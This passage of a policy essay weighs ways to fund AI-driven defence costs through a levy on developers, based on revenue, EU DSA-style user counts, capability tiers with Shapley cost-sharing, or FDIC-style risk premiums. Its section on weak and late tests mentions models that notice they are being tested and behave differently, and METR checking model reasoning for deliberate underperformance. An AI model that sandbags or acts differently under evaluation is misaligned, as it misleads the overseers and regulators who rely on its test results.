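| Bingo halls, adult gaming centres and on-course bookmakers | 0.2% |
| Family entertainment centres, pool betting and machine makers | 0.1% |

An online gambling operator with a yield of £100 million pays a levy of £1.1 million, while a bingo operator with the same yield pays £200,000. The levy raised just under £120 million in its first year, more than the £90 million to £100 million ministers had expected.

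The rates reflect more than harm. The *Government response to the consultation on the structure, distribution and governance* (2024), from DCMS, the ministry responsible for gambling, says they depend on the sector and the nature of the activity. The ministry had raised its original rates because they would have brought in only about £84 million, and gambling firms had asked it to consider the financial pressure on betting shops and casinos. Ordinary gambling taxes are also set for mixed reasons. In the UK government's *The Tax Treatment of Remote Gambling*, ministers chose to abolish bingo duty because bingo is lower risk, but left the duty on betting shops unchanged partly because the shops employ more people.

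An AI levy could also charge different rates on different kinds of sales. Suppose a developer sells $8 billion of translation and $2 billion of access to a model that can find software flaws. If the rate were 0.1% on translation and 1.1% on the model access, it would owe $8 million and $22 million. A single rate of 0.3% would raise the same $30 million, but a smaller firm with $2 billion of translation sales would pay $6 million instead of $2 million.

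The regulator would need evidence about which products people misuse, and it would have to stop firms from relabelling them. That is easier with gambling, because online casinos and bingo halls offer different games, whatever firms call them. A general model is harder to classify, because a customer may use the same subscription to translate a letter and to look for software flaws.

### What a revenue base misses

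Revenue is hard to understate for long. OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing to sell shares to the public, and a firm that understated its revenue to reduce a levy would look less valuable to investors. If the law required firms to explain any difference between their levy returns and their published accounts, most of the remaining disputes would be about revenue shared with partners and AI products sold in bundles.

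A levy on revenue or token sales would collect nothing from models that earn nothing, such as Birch's open-weight model. H.R. 10044 would partly fill this gap for job losses by taxing companies that deploy an open-weight model to cut their workforce costs. The equivalent for defence would be to tax whoever runs the model. But criminals wouldn't file returns, so the charge would fall on banks and hospitals that use the same model to detect attacks. Unreleased models would also escape the levy unless the law put a value on internal use.

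A single rate on revenue also taxes safe and risky sales equally, and it can penalise developers for being careful. Suppose two developers sell the same number of hours of use. One charges $1 an hour, and the other charges $1.20 because it vets its customers and has fewer cases of misuse. The careful developer therefore owes 20% more in levies. A levy per hour or per token would remove that penalty, but it wouldn't reward the vetting.

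## User numbers and reach as the base

A free chatbot may earn almost nothing and still have millions of users, some of whom will misuse it. Unlike a levy on revenue, a levy on user numbers would charge the developer for those users. The European Union already has such a levy under the Digital Services Act (DSA), its main law on online platforms. In August 2026, the European Commission added ChatGPT to the services liable for it.

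### How the EU calculates its fee

The DSA puts the largest online platforms and search engines under the Commission's direct supervision. The Commission can designate a service for this once 10% of the EU's population visits it each month, as Peers (2026) explains in *Digital Services Act*. At present that means 45 million people. Providers of designated services pay an annual fee to cover the cost of supervising them.

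The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1127* (2023) sets out the method. Each year the Commission estimates what supervision will cost in the following year and divides the total among the services:

basic amount for a service = total cost × (U × T) ÷ Σ (U × T)

U is the service's average number of monthly users in the EU, and T is the share of the year for which it is designated. A service with 100 million users that is designated halfway through the year therefore pays the same as one with 50 million users that is designated all year.

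The Commission then adds up the amounts for all of a provider's services. If the sum is more than 0.05% of the provider's worldwide profit in the previous financial year, the provider pays only that 0.05%. The Commission divides the shortfall among the providers still below their own caps, using the same formula, and repeats this until it has allocated the whole cost.

A provider must submit its accounts by the end of August. If it doesn't, the Commission presumes that the cap doesn't apply, which gives firms with low profits a strong reason to cooperate. Providers receive a provisional figure by the end of September, have two weeks to comment on it, and must pay by the end of December.

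The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), published in March, gives the latest totals. The Commission charged providers €54.8 million in 2025 for supervision in 2026, and all of them paid on time. Supervision in 2025 cost €42.6 million, below the forecast of €58.2 million, partly because the Commission recruited staff later than planned. The surplus of about €15.7 million will reduce the estimate for 2027. A defence levy would need a similar correction, since the cost of patching hospitals' systems is harder to forecast than a regulator's payroll.

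### ChatGPT and the profit cap

The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that this figure covers only people who use ChatGPT to search the web, a fraction of its European users. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it can also answer without searching, and has not designated the chat function separately.

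OpenAI's first substantial fee is probably a year away. The period covered by the fee starts four months after the Commission notifies a provider, which for OpenAI is the very end of 2026. The Commission didn't mention a fee in its notice and doesn't appear to have announced one since. If it keeps to its usual timetable, it will set OpenAI's fee for 2027 by the end of November 2027.

OpenAI's fee may well be zero, because the company is unprofitable and the fee is capped at zero for a firm that makes a loss, however many users it has. In a memorandum attached to the regulation, the European Commission says the cap should keep the fee from threatening a provider's viability, including "not affecting it at all in case of losses". The Commission bases the cap on the profit of the whole corporate group, so a profitable company can't avoid the fee by putting its platform in a loss-making subsidiary.

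Other providers would cover OpenAI's share. To see how much this could matter, suppose the three designated search engines had to split a €10 million bill. This example uses the user numbers that PPC Land (2026) reports from the Commission's list.

| Search engine | Monthly users in the EU | Fee without a cap | Fee if OpenAI makes a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Search | 364 million | €5.67 million | €7.54 million |
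| ChatGPT | 159.1 million | €2.48 million | Nothing |
| Bing | 119 million | €1.85 million | €2.46 million |

Google and Microsoft, which owns Bing, would pay OpenAI's €2.48 million between them, although both compete with it in AI. TikTok has argued in court that charging the shortfall to others breaks the DSA's requirement that fees be proportionate to user numbers. The court decided the case on a different point, so the question remains open.

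A profit cap also limits what the levy can raise, because the payers together cannot owe more than 0.05% of their combined profits. Raising the EU's €54.8 million requires about €110 billion of profits, which the largest technology groups easily exceed. Raising $1.6 billion, the earlier estimate for federal cryptography, would require $3.2 trillion of profits.

If a defence levy needs a cap, the cap should therefore be based on revenue. A cap of 0.05% of revenue would limit a firm with $50 billion of sales to paying $25 million, whether or not it made a profit. That is far too little to fund $1.6 billion of work, so the percentage would also have to be higher.

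### The dispute over counting users

For the first fees, in 2023, the Commission used data from Sensor Tower and Similarweb, which estimate app and website traffic, rather than the figures that providers publish. It applied one counting method to every service. Its reasons, as set out in the General Court of the European Union's *TikTok Technology Ltd v European Commission* (2025), were that providers counted users in different ways and with different degrees of precision, and that some claimed their figures were confidential.

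TikTok and Meta sued, and on 10 September 2025 the court annulled the decisions that set their fees. The Commission had only attached its method to each fee decision, and the court held that the method was so central to the fee that the Commission should have adopted it in a delegated act. The Commission has to consult national experts before it adopts such an act, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, can object before it takes effect. The court did not object to the use of a common method or outside data.

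The companies didn't get their money back. The court kept the decisions in force until the Commission corrects the problem, but for no more than 12 months after the judgments become final, because immediate refunds could have left the supervisors without funds.

The Commission has appealed in both cases, so the 12 months have not begun. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment* dates the Meta appeal to 20 November 2025. In March 2026 the Commission listed eleven pending cases: the two appeals over the 2023 fees, three challenges to the 2024 fees and six to the 2025 fees. Meta, TikTok and Google challenged the 2024 fees, and Amazon, Zalando and the pornography site Stripchat joined them in challenging the 2025 fees.

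Nothing appears to have replaced the annulled method. *EU platform user-counting rules create legal uncertainty beyond Big Tech* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported in August that services still lacked a clear way to count users, which could decide whether smaller and hybrid services cross the 45 million threshold.

The court noted that the fee depends on how many users a service has relative to the others, not on the absolute number. The same is true of any fixed bill divided by users. If two developers, Alder and Birch, have 80 million and 20 million users, Alder owes 80% of the bill. Overestimating both firms' users by 20% leaves that share unchanged, but overestimating only Alder's by 20% raises it to about 83%. A rough method can therefore be fair if it is wrong by the same percentage for everyone. That is less likely if one developer's customers mostly use an app and another's mostly reach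 the model through other companies' software, which traffic trackers can't easily measure.

The companies are disputing shares of about €55 million a year. They would have much more reason to sue over a defence levy of $1.6 billion, so the law or a formal rule should set the method for counting users before the first bill goes out.

### Who counts as a user

The DSA counts people who actively view or interact with a service, according to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT search grows rapidly in Europe*. This definition suits a website that people visit directly, but AI developers also supply their models in ways that make users hard to count.

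Many businesses reach a model through an API, a connection that lets their own software send it requests. If a bank builds Alder's model into an app with 5 million customers, Alder could report one user or 5 million. The larger figure is a better guide to how many people might misuse the model or come to harm, but only the bank knows it. The law could require the bank to report that figure to Alder, or it could convert tokens into users. If a typical person uses a million tokens a month, a customer that buys 5 trillion would count as 5 million people. But the levy would then really be a charge on tokens, and it would be simpler to define it that way.

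When one firm builds a product on another's model, the law also has to specify which of them pays. The Commission suggested in October 2025 that large AI models could come under the DSA if a designated service integrated them, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*. If a social network added Birch's model, the network's owner would then pay. That makes sense for a fee that funds supervision of the network, but a defence levy charged this way would exempt Birch, even though Birch trained the model and decides which safeguards to build into it.

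Charging the developer creates a different problem, since one person might use Birch's model through a social network, a shopping app and an office program. To count that person once, Birch would need the three companies to share information that identifies their customers. Accepting some double counting and applying the same rule to every developer would be less intrusive.

User numbers are an even worse measure for autonomous agents, programs that use a model to carry out long tasks with little supervision. A fraudster who runs 1,000 agents day and night counts as one user, and so does someone who asks for a recipe once a month. Counting each agent wouldn't help much, because a developer could redesign its software so that one agent did the work of 1,000.

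The users of a downloaded model may be impossible to count. Birch can count downloads of its open-weight model, but one copy might serve a company with 50,000 staff while another sits unused on a student's laptop. Under a levy that followed the DSA's approach, the model would probably count as having no users.

### Harms that grow with reach

Some harms increase with the number of people a service reaches. *Brussels charges Meta over scam ads on Facebook and Instagram* (Stanciuc, 3 December 2026) reports preliminary findings in which the European Commission accuses Meta of letting scam advertisements reach millions of people. The victims are the platforms' own users, so a service with twice as many users exposes roughly twice as many people. The same is true of a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice or encourages delusions.

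When someone commits fraud with an AI model, the fraudster is the user, and the victims may never have used the model. User numbers still work as a proxy if about the same proportion of each developer's users are dishonest. In the running example, Alder has 80% of the users and its service accounts for 80% of the misuse costs, so it would pay exactly its share. But if the levy also had to cover the $75 million in costs from Birch's open-weight model, Alder would pay $80 million and Birch $20 million, which is the reverse of what their models cost others.

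For some harms a single user is enough, such as someone who designs a pathogen or finds a flaw in software that every hospital runs. Reach still has some effect on these, because a larger group is more likely to include such a person. If each user has a probability q of being one, the chance that N users include at least one is

1 − (1 − q)^N

With q at one in 10 million, the chance rises quickly and then levels off, while a levy on users keeps growing:

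| Users | Chance of at least one dangerous user | Levy at $1 a user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10% | $1 million |
| 10 million | 63% | $10 million |
| 100 million | Almost 100% | $100 million |

When a service grows from 10 million users to 100 million, a per-user levy rises tenfold, but the chance of at least one attack rises by only about 60%. If one attack would do most of the damage, the largest services would pay far too much compared with medium-sized ones.

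The calculation also assumes that dangerous people are spread evenly across models. But someone planning an attack would look for a capable model with weak safeguards. A specialised model for finding software flaws could be a greater threat with 1,000 users than a homework helper with 100 million, yet the homework helper's developer would owe 100,000 times as much.

This is the main way a levy based on user numbers fails to spare low-risk firms. Such a levy is especially hard on free services. A charge of $1 per user per year is small compared with a $20 monthly subscription, but it could be more than a developer earns from someone who uses the free version occasionally. Some developers would probably respond by restricting free access. That would reduce the number of users, but it would mostly keep out harmless people, since a serious criminal can afford a subscription.

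### Ways to lower the count

A levy based on user numbers gives developers a reason to change how people access a model, and some of those changes would make misuse harder to stop.

If a levy counts only people with accounts, a developer can lower its bill by letting anyone use its chatbot without logging in, which also makes it harder to recognise and ban abusive users. If the levy counts devices, someone who uses a phone and a laptop without logging in appears as two users, and the developer can lower its bill by asking people to log in and removing the duplicates. A defence levy should therefore count every logged-out device as a user. This overstates the number of users, but it rewards developers for knowing who their customers are.

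A developer could reduce its user count by selling through resellers. If Alder stopped selling directly to 200 million people and instead supplied ten companies with 20 million customers each, it could claim to have ten users, and none of the resellers would reach a threshold of 45 million. To prevent this, the law would have to add the resellers' customers to Alder's total and require the resellers to report how many they have.

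A developer might also dispute which features count as part of the service. WhatsApp's designation in January 2026 was based on the 51.7 million people who use its Channels feature, according to PPC Land, and ChatGPT's count includes only users of its search feature. If a levy counted only search users, OpenAI could lower its count by having ChatGPT answer more questions without searching the web. The same people would still use the chatbot, though its answers might be less accurate. A defence levy could avoid this by counting everyone who uses the model, whichever features they use.

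Firms near a threshold have the most to gain from small changes in their user counts. Roblox, a gaming platform designated on the same day as ChatGPT, declared 46.6 million users, 1.6 million above the threshold. A platform that falls below the threshold can lose its designation, which would free it from both the fee and the stricter rules. Providers supply their own figures, and the Commission lists them without endorsing the methods behind them.

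The choice between weekly and monthly counts can change each developer's bill even if every developer reports accurately. If 10 million people use one chatbot every day and 40 million use another once a month, spread evenly over the month, a monthly count gives the first chatbot 20% of the users. Only about 9 million people use the second in any one week, so a weekly count gives the first 52%. Each developer would lobby for the count that gave it the smaller share.

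Weekly user counts are probably better than monthly ones for a defence levy, because fraud and harm to users both depend on how much people use a model, and a monthly count includes someone who visits once on the same terms as someone who visits daily. A weekly count still doesn't show whether someone used the model for one hour or 50, so hours or tokens would be better still where the developer can measure them.

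Averaging over long periods also makes user figures lag behind actual use. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* reports 185.6 million monthly users of ChatGPT search in the EU for the six months to 30 September 2026, 17% more than the figure at its designation a month earlier. The service had 41.3 million in the six months to March 2025 and about 120 million in the six months after that. The DSA fee is based on the information available on 31 August, so a service growing that fast could pay for only a third of the users it has when the bill arrives. A levy could correct this the following year by recalculating each firm's share from its actual user numbers.

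## Capability tiers as the base

A levy based on capability tiers charges developers according to what their models can do in tests. Unlike a levy on revenue or users, it would cover unreleased models, and it would charge nothing for a very large translation model with no dangerous abilities. Its weak point is the testing, because a few results could change a developer's bill by tens of millions of dollars.

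### How a tiered levy would run

The regulator would choose abilities that are expensive to defend against, such as finding software flaws or helping to design pathogens. It would divide each ability into tiers and write a test with a pass mark for each tier. After testing a developer's models, including unreleased ones, it would place the developer in the highest tier that any of them reached.

Here is an invented set of tiers for attacks on software. A model passes a tier if it completes half of that tier's tasks.

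| Tier | What the model can do | What defenders have to do | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find flaws in common software | Patch much faster | $90 million |
| 2 | Turn a flaw into a working attack | Watch their networks day and night | $60 million |
| 3 | Break into a defended network without help | Rebuild networks so that a break-in can't spread | $50 million |

Each cost comes on top of those for the lower tiers, so defenders spend $200 million in all once a model reaches tier 3.

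A tier should start where defenders have to do something new. A rise from 60% to 80% on a coding benchmark may not change how a hospital has to defend itself, in which case it shouldn't change any developer's levy. Biology would need its own tiers, since a model that can break into networks may be useless for designing a pathogen. A developer would pay the sum of its cyber and biology levies.

### Why developers' own tiers don't match

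Several developers already sort their models into tiers under voluntary safety frameworks. OpenAI's 2025 framework had two levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Google DeepMind's framework of the same year also covered harmful manipulation of people. Anthropic's 2025 policy had formal thresholds for weapons and AI research but none for cyberattacks. OpenAI and Google DeepMind could therefore have placed a hacking model in a cyber tier, but Anthropic had no such tier for the same model.

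Anthropic's policy of July 2026 has a different kind of threshold, which Cotra (2026) describes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic meets it when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and the speed-up is plausibly due to AI. In early November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thought it already had. Such a threshold may work well as a warning, but a levy triggered by it would charge firms for expecting rapid progress, and they would soon lower their forecasts.

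The frameworks differ because each developer wrote its own to decide when it needed stronger safeguards, and nobody needed the levels to match. If a levy used those levels, the developer with the strictest framework would owe the most. A regulator could borrow some of the tests, but it would have to set the tiers itself.

### The airport game

Airports have a similar problem with runways. A large jet needs a longer runway than a small plane, but the small plane can use the longer runway too. In 1973 Stephen Littlechild and Guillermo Owen analysed a simple way to divide the cost. All aircraft share the cost of the stretch that the smallest one needs. Only those that need a longer runway share the cost of the next stretch, and so on.

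For AI, the developers take the place of the aircraft and the tiers take the place of the stretches of runway. A developer in tier j owes

C₁ ÷ n₁ + C₂ ÷ n₂ + … + C_j ÷ n_j

where C_k is the extra cost of defending against tier k, and n_k is the number of developers that have reached tier k or gone beyond it.

Suppose Cedar, a third invented developer, reaches tier 1, Birch reaches tier 2 and Alder reaches tier 3.

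| Tier | Extra cost | Cedar pays | Birch pays | Alder pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90 million | $30 million | $30 million | $30 million |
| 2 | $60 million | Nothing | $30 million | $30 million |
| 3 | $50 million | Nothing | Nothing | $50 million |
| Total | $200 million | $30 million | $60 million | $110 million |

Littlechild and Owen proved that this rule gives the Shapley value, Lloyd Shapley's 1953 general method of dividing a joint cost. Under this method, the developers arrive one at a time, and each pays what it adds to the total. A developer's share is its average payment over all possible orders of arrival. Three developers can arrive in six orders, and the table shows what each developer adds, in millions of dollars.

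| Order of arrival | Cedar | Birch | Alder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar, Birch, Alder | 90 | 60 | 50 |
| Cedar, Alder, Birch | 90 | 0 | 110 |
| Birch, Cedar, Alder | 0 | 150 | 50 |
| Birch, Alder, Cedar | 0 | 150 | 50 |
| Alder, Birch, Cedar | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Alder, Cedar, Birch | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Average | 30 | 60 | 110 |

The two methods agree for any number of developers. A developer adds the cost of tier k, C_k, only if it arrives before everyone else who reaches that tier. If n_k developers reach the tier and the order is random, the chance of that is one in n_k, so on average each adds C_k ÷ n_k. The rule therefore combines the marginal and average views of who should pay. Each developer pays what it adds on average across all possible orders, so nobody has to establish who was really first.

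Shapley proved that his is the only method with four properties:

- The payments add up to the whole cost.
- Two developers that add the same amount in every case pay the same.
- A developer that never adds anything pays nothing.
- If a cost has two parts, such as software and biology, dividing them separately gives the same bills as dividing the sum.

Under the airport rule, no group of developers subsidises the rest, either. Cedar and Birch together pay $90 million, less than the $150 million it would cost to defend against those two alone. A newcomer also never raises an existing developer's bill. If a fourth developer reached tier 2, Alder's bill would fall to $92.5 million, Birch's to $42.5 million and Cedar's to $22.5 million.

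The rule doesn't adjust for company size, so a start-up in tier 3 would owe as much as the largest company there. It also rewards mergers. If Cedar and Birch combined, they would pay $75 million instead of $90 million, and Alder would pay the difference. The rule covers only capability costs, so use costs and copy costs need separate charges.

Latecomers are easier to deal with if the regulator collects each tier's cost in instalments. Suppose it collects the $90 million for tier 1 over three years, and Alder reaches the tier a year before Birch and Cedar. Alder pays the first $30 million alone and the three split the remaining $60 million equally, so Alder pays $50 million and the others pay $20 million each. A developer that arrives in the fifth year pays nothing for patching that hospitals have already finished, though it would share any costs that continue.

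### METR's time horizons

The best-known attempt to measure AI capability on a single scale comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs a model on each task six times and fits a curve:

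chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, and b sets how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, h, is the task length at which its success rate is 50%. Models usually finish tasks several times faster than people, so h doesn't measure how long a model can work alone.

In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

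Models do worse where success is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff found none of the designs useful. The gap between benchmark results and ordinary work is also large. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) finds that, at an 80% success rate, time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. This gap matters less for cyberattacks than for office work, because an attacker can easily check whether an attack worked.

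For a levy, the bigger problem is precision. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If tiers started at 8, 16 and 32 hours, a model with that result could belong in any of them, or in none. Alder's bill in the airport example could be anything from zero to $110 million. METR has since added longer tasks, which should help, but part of the uncertainty comes from the human completion times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, finds that plausible errors in those times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though the doubling time would barely change.

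The regulator could soften the effect by charging in proportion to the probability that a model has reached a tier. If tests gave Birch a 60% chance of being in tier 2, it would pay 60% of its $30 million share, or $18 million, and Alder would pay the other $42 million. A slightly better or worse test result would change the levy only slightly.

Equal multiples of a time horizon don't represent equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A rule that added a tier for every tenfold increase in time horizon would therefore be arbitrary.

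Time horizons also leave out most of the information needed to set a defence levy. They don't cover biology, and they vary widely between fields. METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight. The 50% success rate is also poorly suited to crime, because an attacker can keep trying. A model that succeeds one time in five has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, though. On tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third. A regulator could use a general time horizon to decide which models to examine, then test them on specific attacks to set the tier.

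### Perplexity and Anthropic's reply

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1 ÷ N) × Σ ln p_i)

N is the number of tokens in the text, and p_i is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4. Lower perplexity is better. Developers usually report its logarithm, which they call the loss.

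OpenAI's chief scientist proposed using perplexity to compare developers (Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*). On 30 November the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, went further and suggested that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, with perplexity as the shared measure. They didn't specify the first limit or who would check compliance (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

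The proposal concerns limits on development, but a levy could also use perplexity to set its tiers. A developer can calculate perplexity before releasing a model, and nobody has to build a test for each dangerous ability. Unlike training compute, perplexity would also reflect improvements in training methods.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which included Anthropic's own figures. He calls loss an excellent research tool but argues that it misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. Loss measures a model after pre-training, before reinforcement learning has taught it to write code or solve scientific problems.

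The numbers support Kaplan on the first point. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). According to a Chinese summary of Kaplan's figures (极客慢生活, 2026, *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*), GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and a capability score of 137, while o3's loss was between 0.902 and 0.904. A tier for models with a loss below 0.89 would have included GPT-4.5 and missed the more capable o3. Perplexity also differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

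Gaming is also a serious problem, because a developer can lower its levy just by making its model predict text badly. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that gives zero probability to any text containing the letter Z, so its perplexity is infinite. An auditor would spot that trick, but might find it hard to judge a developer that changed how it divided text into tokens, or trained its model on something other than predicting the next token. Larsen and colleagues think auditors would catch the most blatant gaming, and they still support the proposal as it stands, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance. They would favour it much more if it also stopped developers from building up unused advances in training methods.

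That is a reasonable position on limits, where any slowdown may be worth having. But a levy has to divide a bill between competitors, and a measure that ranks o3 below GPT-4.5 would divide it wrongly. Perplexity would be more useful as a cross-check, since a very low loss combined with poor results on the tests for dangerous abilities would be a reason to test again.

### Weak tests and late tests

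Developers can lower a model's test results without changing its abilities, for example by giving the tester poor software tools for the model to work with or too few tokens. Models can also notice that they are being tested and behave differently, which makes the results weaker evidence.

Under the airport rule, weak testing can move costs to rivals. If Birch's model scores low enough to be placed in tier 1, Birch's bill falls from $60 million to $30 million and Alder's rises from $110 million to $140 million. If Alder hides its tier 3 ability, no developer pays the $50 million and the hospitals have to cover it.

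The regulator should therefore run the tests or hire someone independent to do so. METR says a time-horizon evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, which is manageable for a few dozen models a year. Testers would also need information that only the developer has. When METR evaluated GPT-5 (*Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025), it used AI to review the model's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance. It also had OpenAI answer an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading. A levy law could require similar answers and penalise false ones.

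Confidentiality makes this harder. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The redactions are understandable, but Alder couldn't challenge Birch's tier if the evidence for it were secret. An appeals body that could see the full results would be a better check than publication.

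Delayed testing is easier to prevent. A developer that finished a model in November might put off testing until January to escape a year's charge. The levy could apply from the end of training, whenever the test took place, and the law could presume that an untested model belonged in the top tier. Training compute could stand in for capability in deciding which models the presumption covers, so that small developers wouldn't have to prove their models harmless.

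### Tiers that age

If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about tenfold in a year, so a tier that only the best models reach today could include many ordinary ones a year from now. Tiers based on perplexity might become outdated just as unpredictably. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, show that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A tier covering a 0.1 range of loss would have lasted four and a half years at the old rate, but lasts less than eight months at the new one.

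One response is to define tiers relative to the frontier. The top tier might include every model with at least a quarter of the longest time horizon. This rule needs no updating and spares developers that are far behind. But if Birch's model has a horizon of 27 hours and Alder releases one with 120, Birch drops out of the top tier, although its model can attack hospitals as well as before. Relative tiers would also charge some developer even if the best model threatened no one. They make more sense for a corrective levy meant to slow the leaders down.

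Fixed tiers are better for a defence levy, as long as the regulator updates the defence costs assigned to each tier every year. The tiers then do little harm as they age, because each developer pays a smaller share as more of them reach tier 1, and the total cost falls once hospitals have finished patching. The regulator would add a tier when a new ability gave defenders new work, and close an old one when it no longer created defence costs.

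### Safeguards and open weights

Strong filters around a dangerous model should lower a charge on use rather than the developer's tier, because they mainly reduce misuse of the developer's service. Hospitals have to patch their systems even if the first capable model is well guarded, because filters fail and other developers catch up. Deciding how good the filters are would also require rating a firm's safety practice, which belongs in a risk-rated premium. Developers with strong filters will still want a lower tier, and there is a case for granting it, since otherwise the levy gives them no reward for the filters.

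The tier should therefore depend on what a model can do with its filters off. If a developer removed the dangerous ability itself, for example by leaving certain biology papers out of the training data, the model would fail the test and fall into a lower tier without any special rule.

An open-weight model needs a tougher test because anyone who downloads it can train it further. The regulator should therefore do some additional training before testing it. The result may put the model in a higher tier, but publishing it shouldn't automatically do so. Suppose Birch publishes its tier 2 model and the regulator moves it up to tier 3 as a penalty. Birch and Alder now split the $50 million for tier 3, so each owes $85 million. Alder's bill has fallen by $25 million because Birch released a dangerous model, and nobody has paid the $75 million that the release costs others. If Birch instead stayed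 in tier 2 and paid a separate charge for those copy costs, it would owe $135 million and Alder would still owe $110 million.

The law also has to cover companies that adapt Birch's model. If each of them counted as a tier 2 developer, there could be thousands of payers, and Birch's share of the cost would almost vanish. Only a company that trained the model into a higher tier should count.

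## Premiums set by an advance assessment of risk

Unlike capability tiers, a risk-rated premium can reflect a developer's filters and how well it guards its weights, because a rater assesses the firm as well as its models. Banks have paid risk-rated levies for decades.

Most such levies multiply a measure of size by a measure of risk. When the levy has to raise a fixed total, the formula is

a firm's payment = total cost × (E × R) ÷ Σ (E × R)

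E is the firm's exposure, meaning the amount of activity that could cause a loss, and R is its risk multiplier. Suppose two developers sell the same amount of usage and must split a $40 million bill. If the rater gives the one that vets its customers a multiplier of 0.5 and the other 1.5, the first pays $10 million and the second pays $30 million.

### US deposit insurance

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) repays depositors when an American bank fails. Congress created it in 1933 and required it to charge every bank the same rate, according to the FDIC's own history. It moved to risk-based premiums after a wave of bank failures in the 1980s.

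A bank's exposure is its average total assets minus its average tangible equity, which is roughly the amount it has borrowed, including deposits. The rate comes from a scorecard. For large banks, the Code of Federal Regulations (2023) sets out these steps:

1. The FDIC gives the bank a performance score out of 100, where a higher score means more risk. Examiners' ratings count for 30%, the bank's ability to withstand losses on its assets for 50%, and its ability to withstand a loss of funding for 20%.
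2. It multiplies that score by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2, depending on how much the insurance fund would lose if the bank failed.
3. It can then move the result by up to 15 points for important risks that the scorecard misses. The final score, S, has to be between 30 and 90.
4. It converts the score into a rate:

rate = minimum + (1.4245 × (S ÷ 100)³ − 0.0385) × (maximum − minimum)

Rates in the 2023 schedule range from 5 to 32 basis points (hundredths of a percent). Further adjustments for the bank's sources of funding can take the final rate as low as 2.5 or as high as 42. The table shows what a bank with an exposure of $90 billion would pay before these adjustments.

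| Score | Rate in basis points | Yearly premium |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5.0 | $45 million |
| 40 | 6.4 | $58 million |
| 55 | 10.4 | $93 million |
| 70 | 17.2 | $154 million |
| 90 | 32.0 | $288 million |

If this bank scores 55 points on the scorecard, the FDIC has discretion to set its premium anywhere from $58 million to $154 million.

Banks rarely challenge their scores, though. The FDIC's *Large and Highly Complex Bank Requests for Adjustments to Total Score* lists ten requests between January 2018 and June 2025, and the FDIC granted five. Two of the successful banks held many government-guaranteed loans, whose risk the scorecard's standard loss rates overstated. The FDIC doesn't adjust a score by less than five points, which keeps out small disputes. A five-point reduction would save the bank in the table about $14 million a year.

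Under a June 2026 proposal, large banks could also lower their rate by up to one basis point by sharing data that would help the FDIC manage and sell them after a failure (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). The full discount would save the same bank $9 million a year. An AI regulator could offer a similar discount to developers that gave it useful evidence, even if that evidence was unflattering.

### The EU's Single Resolution Fund

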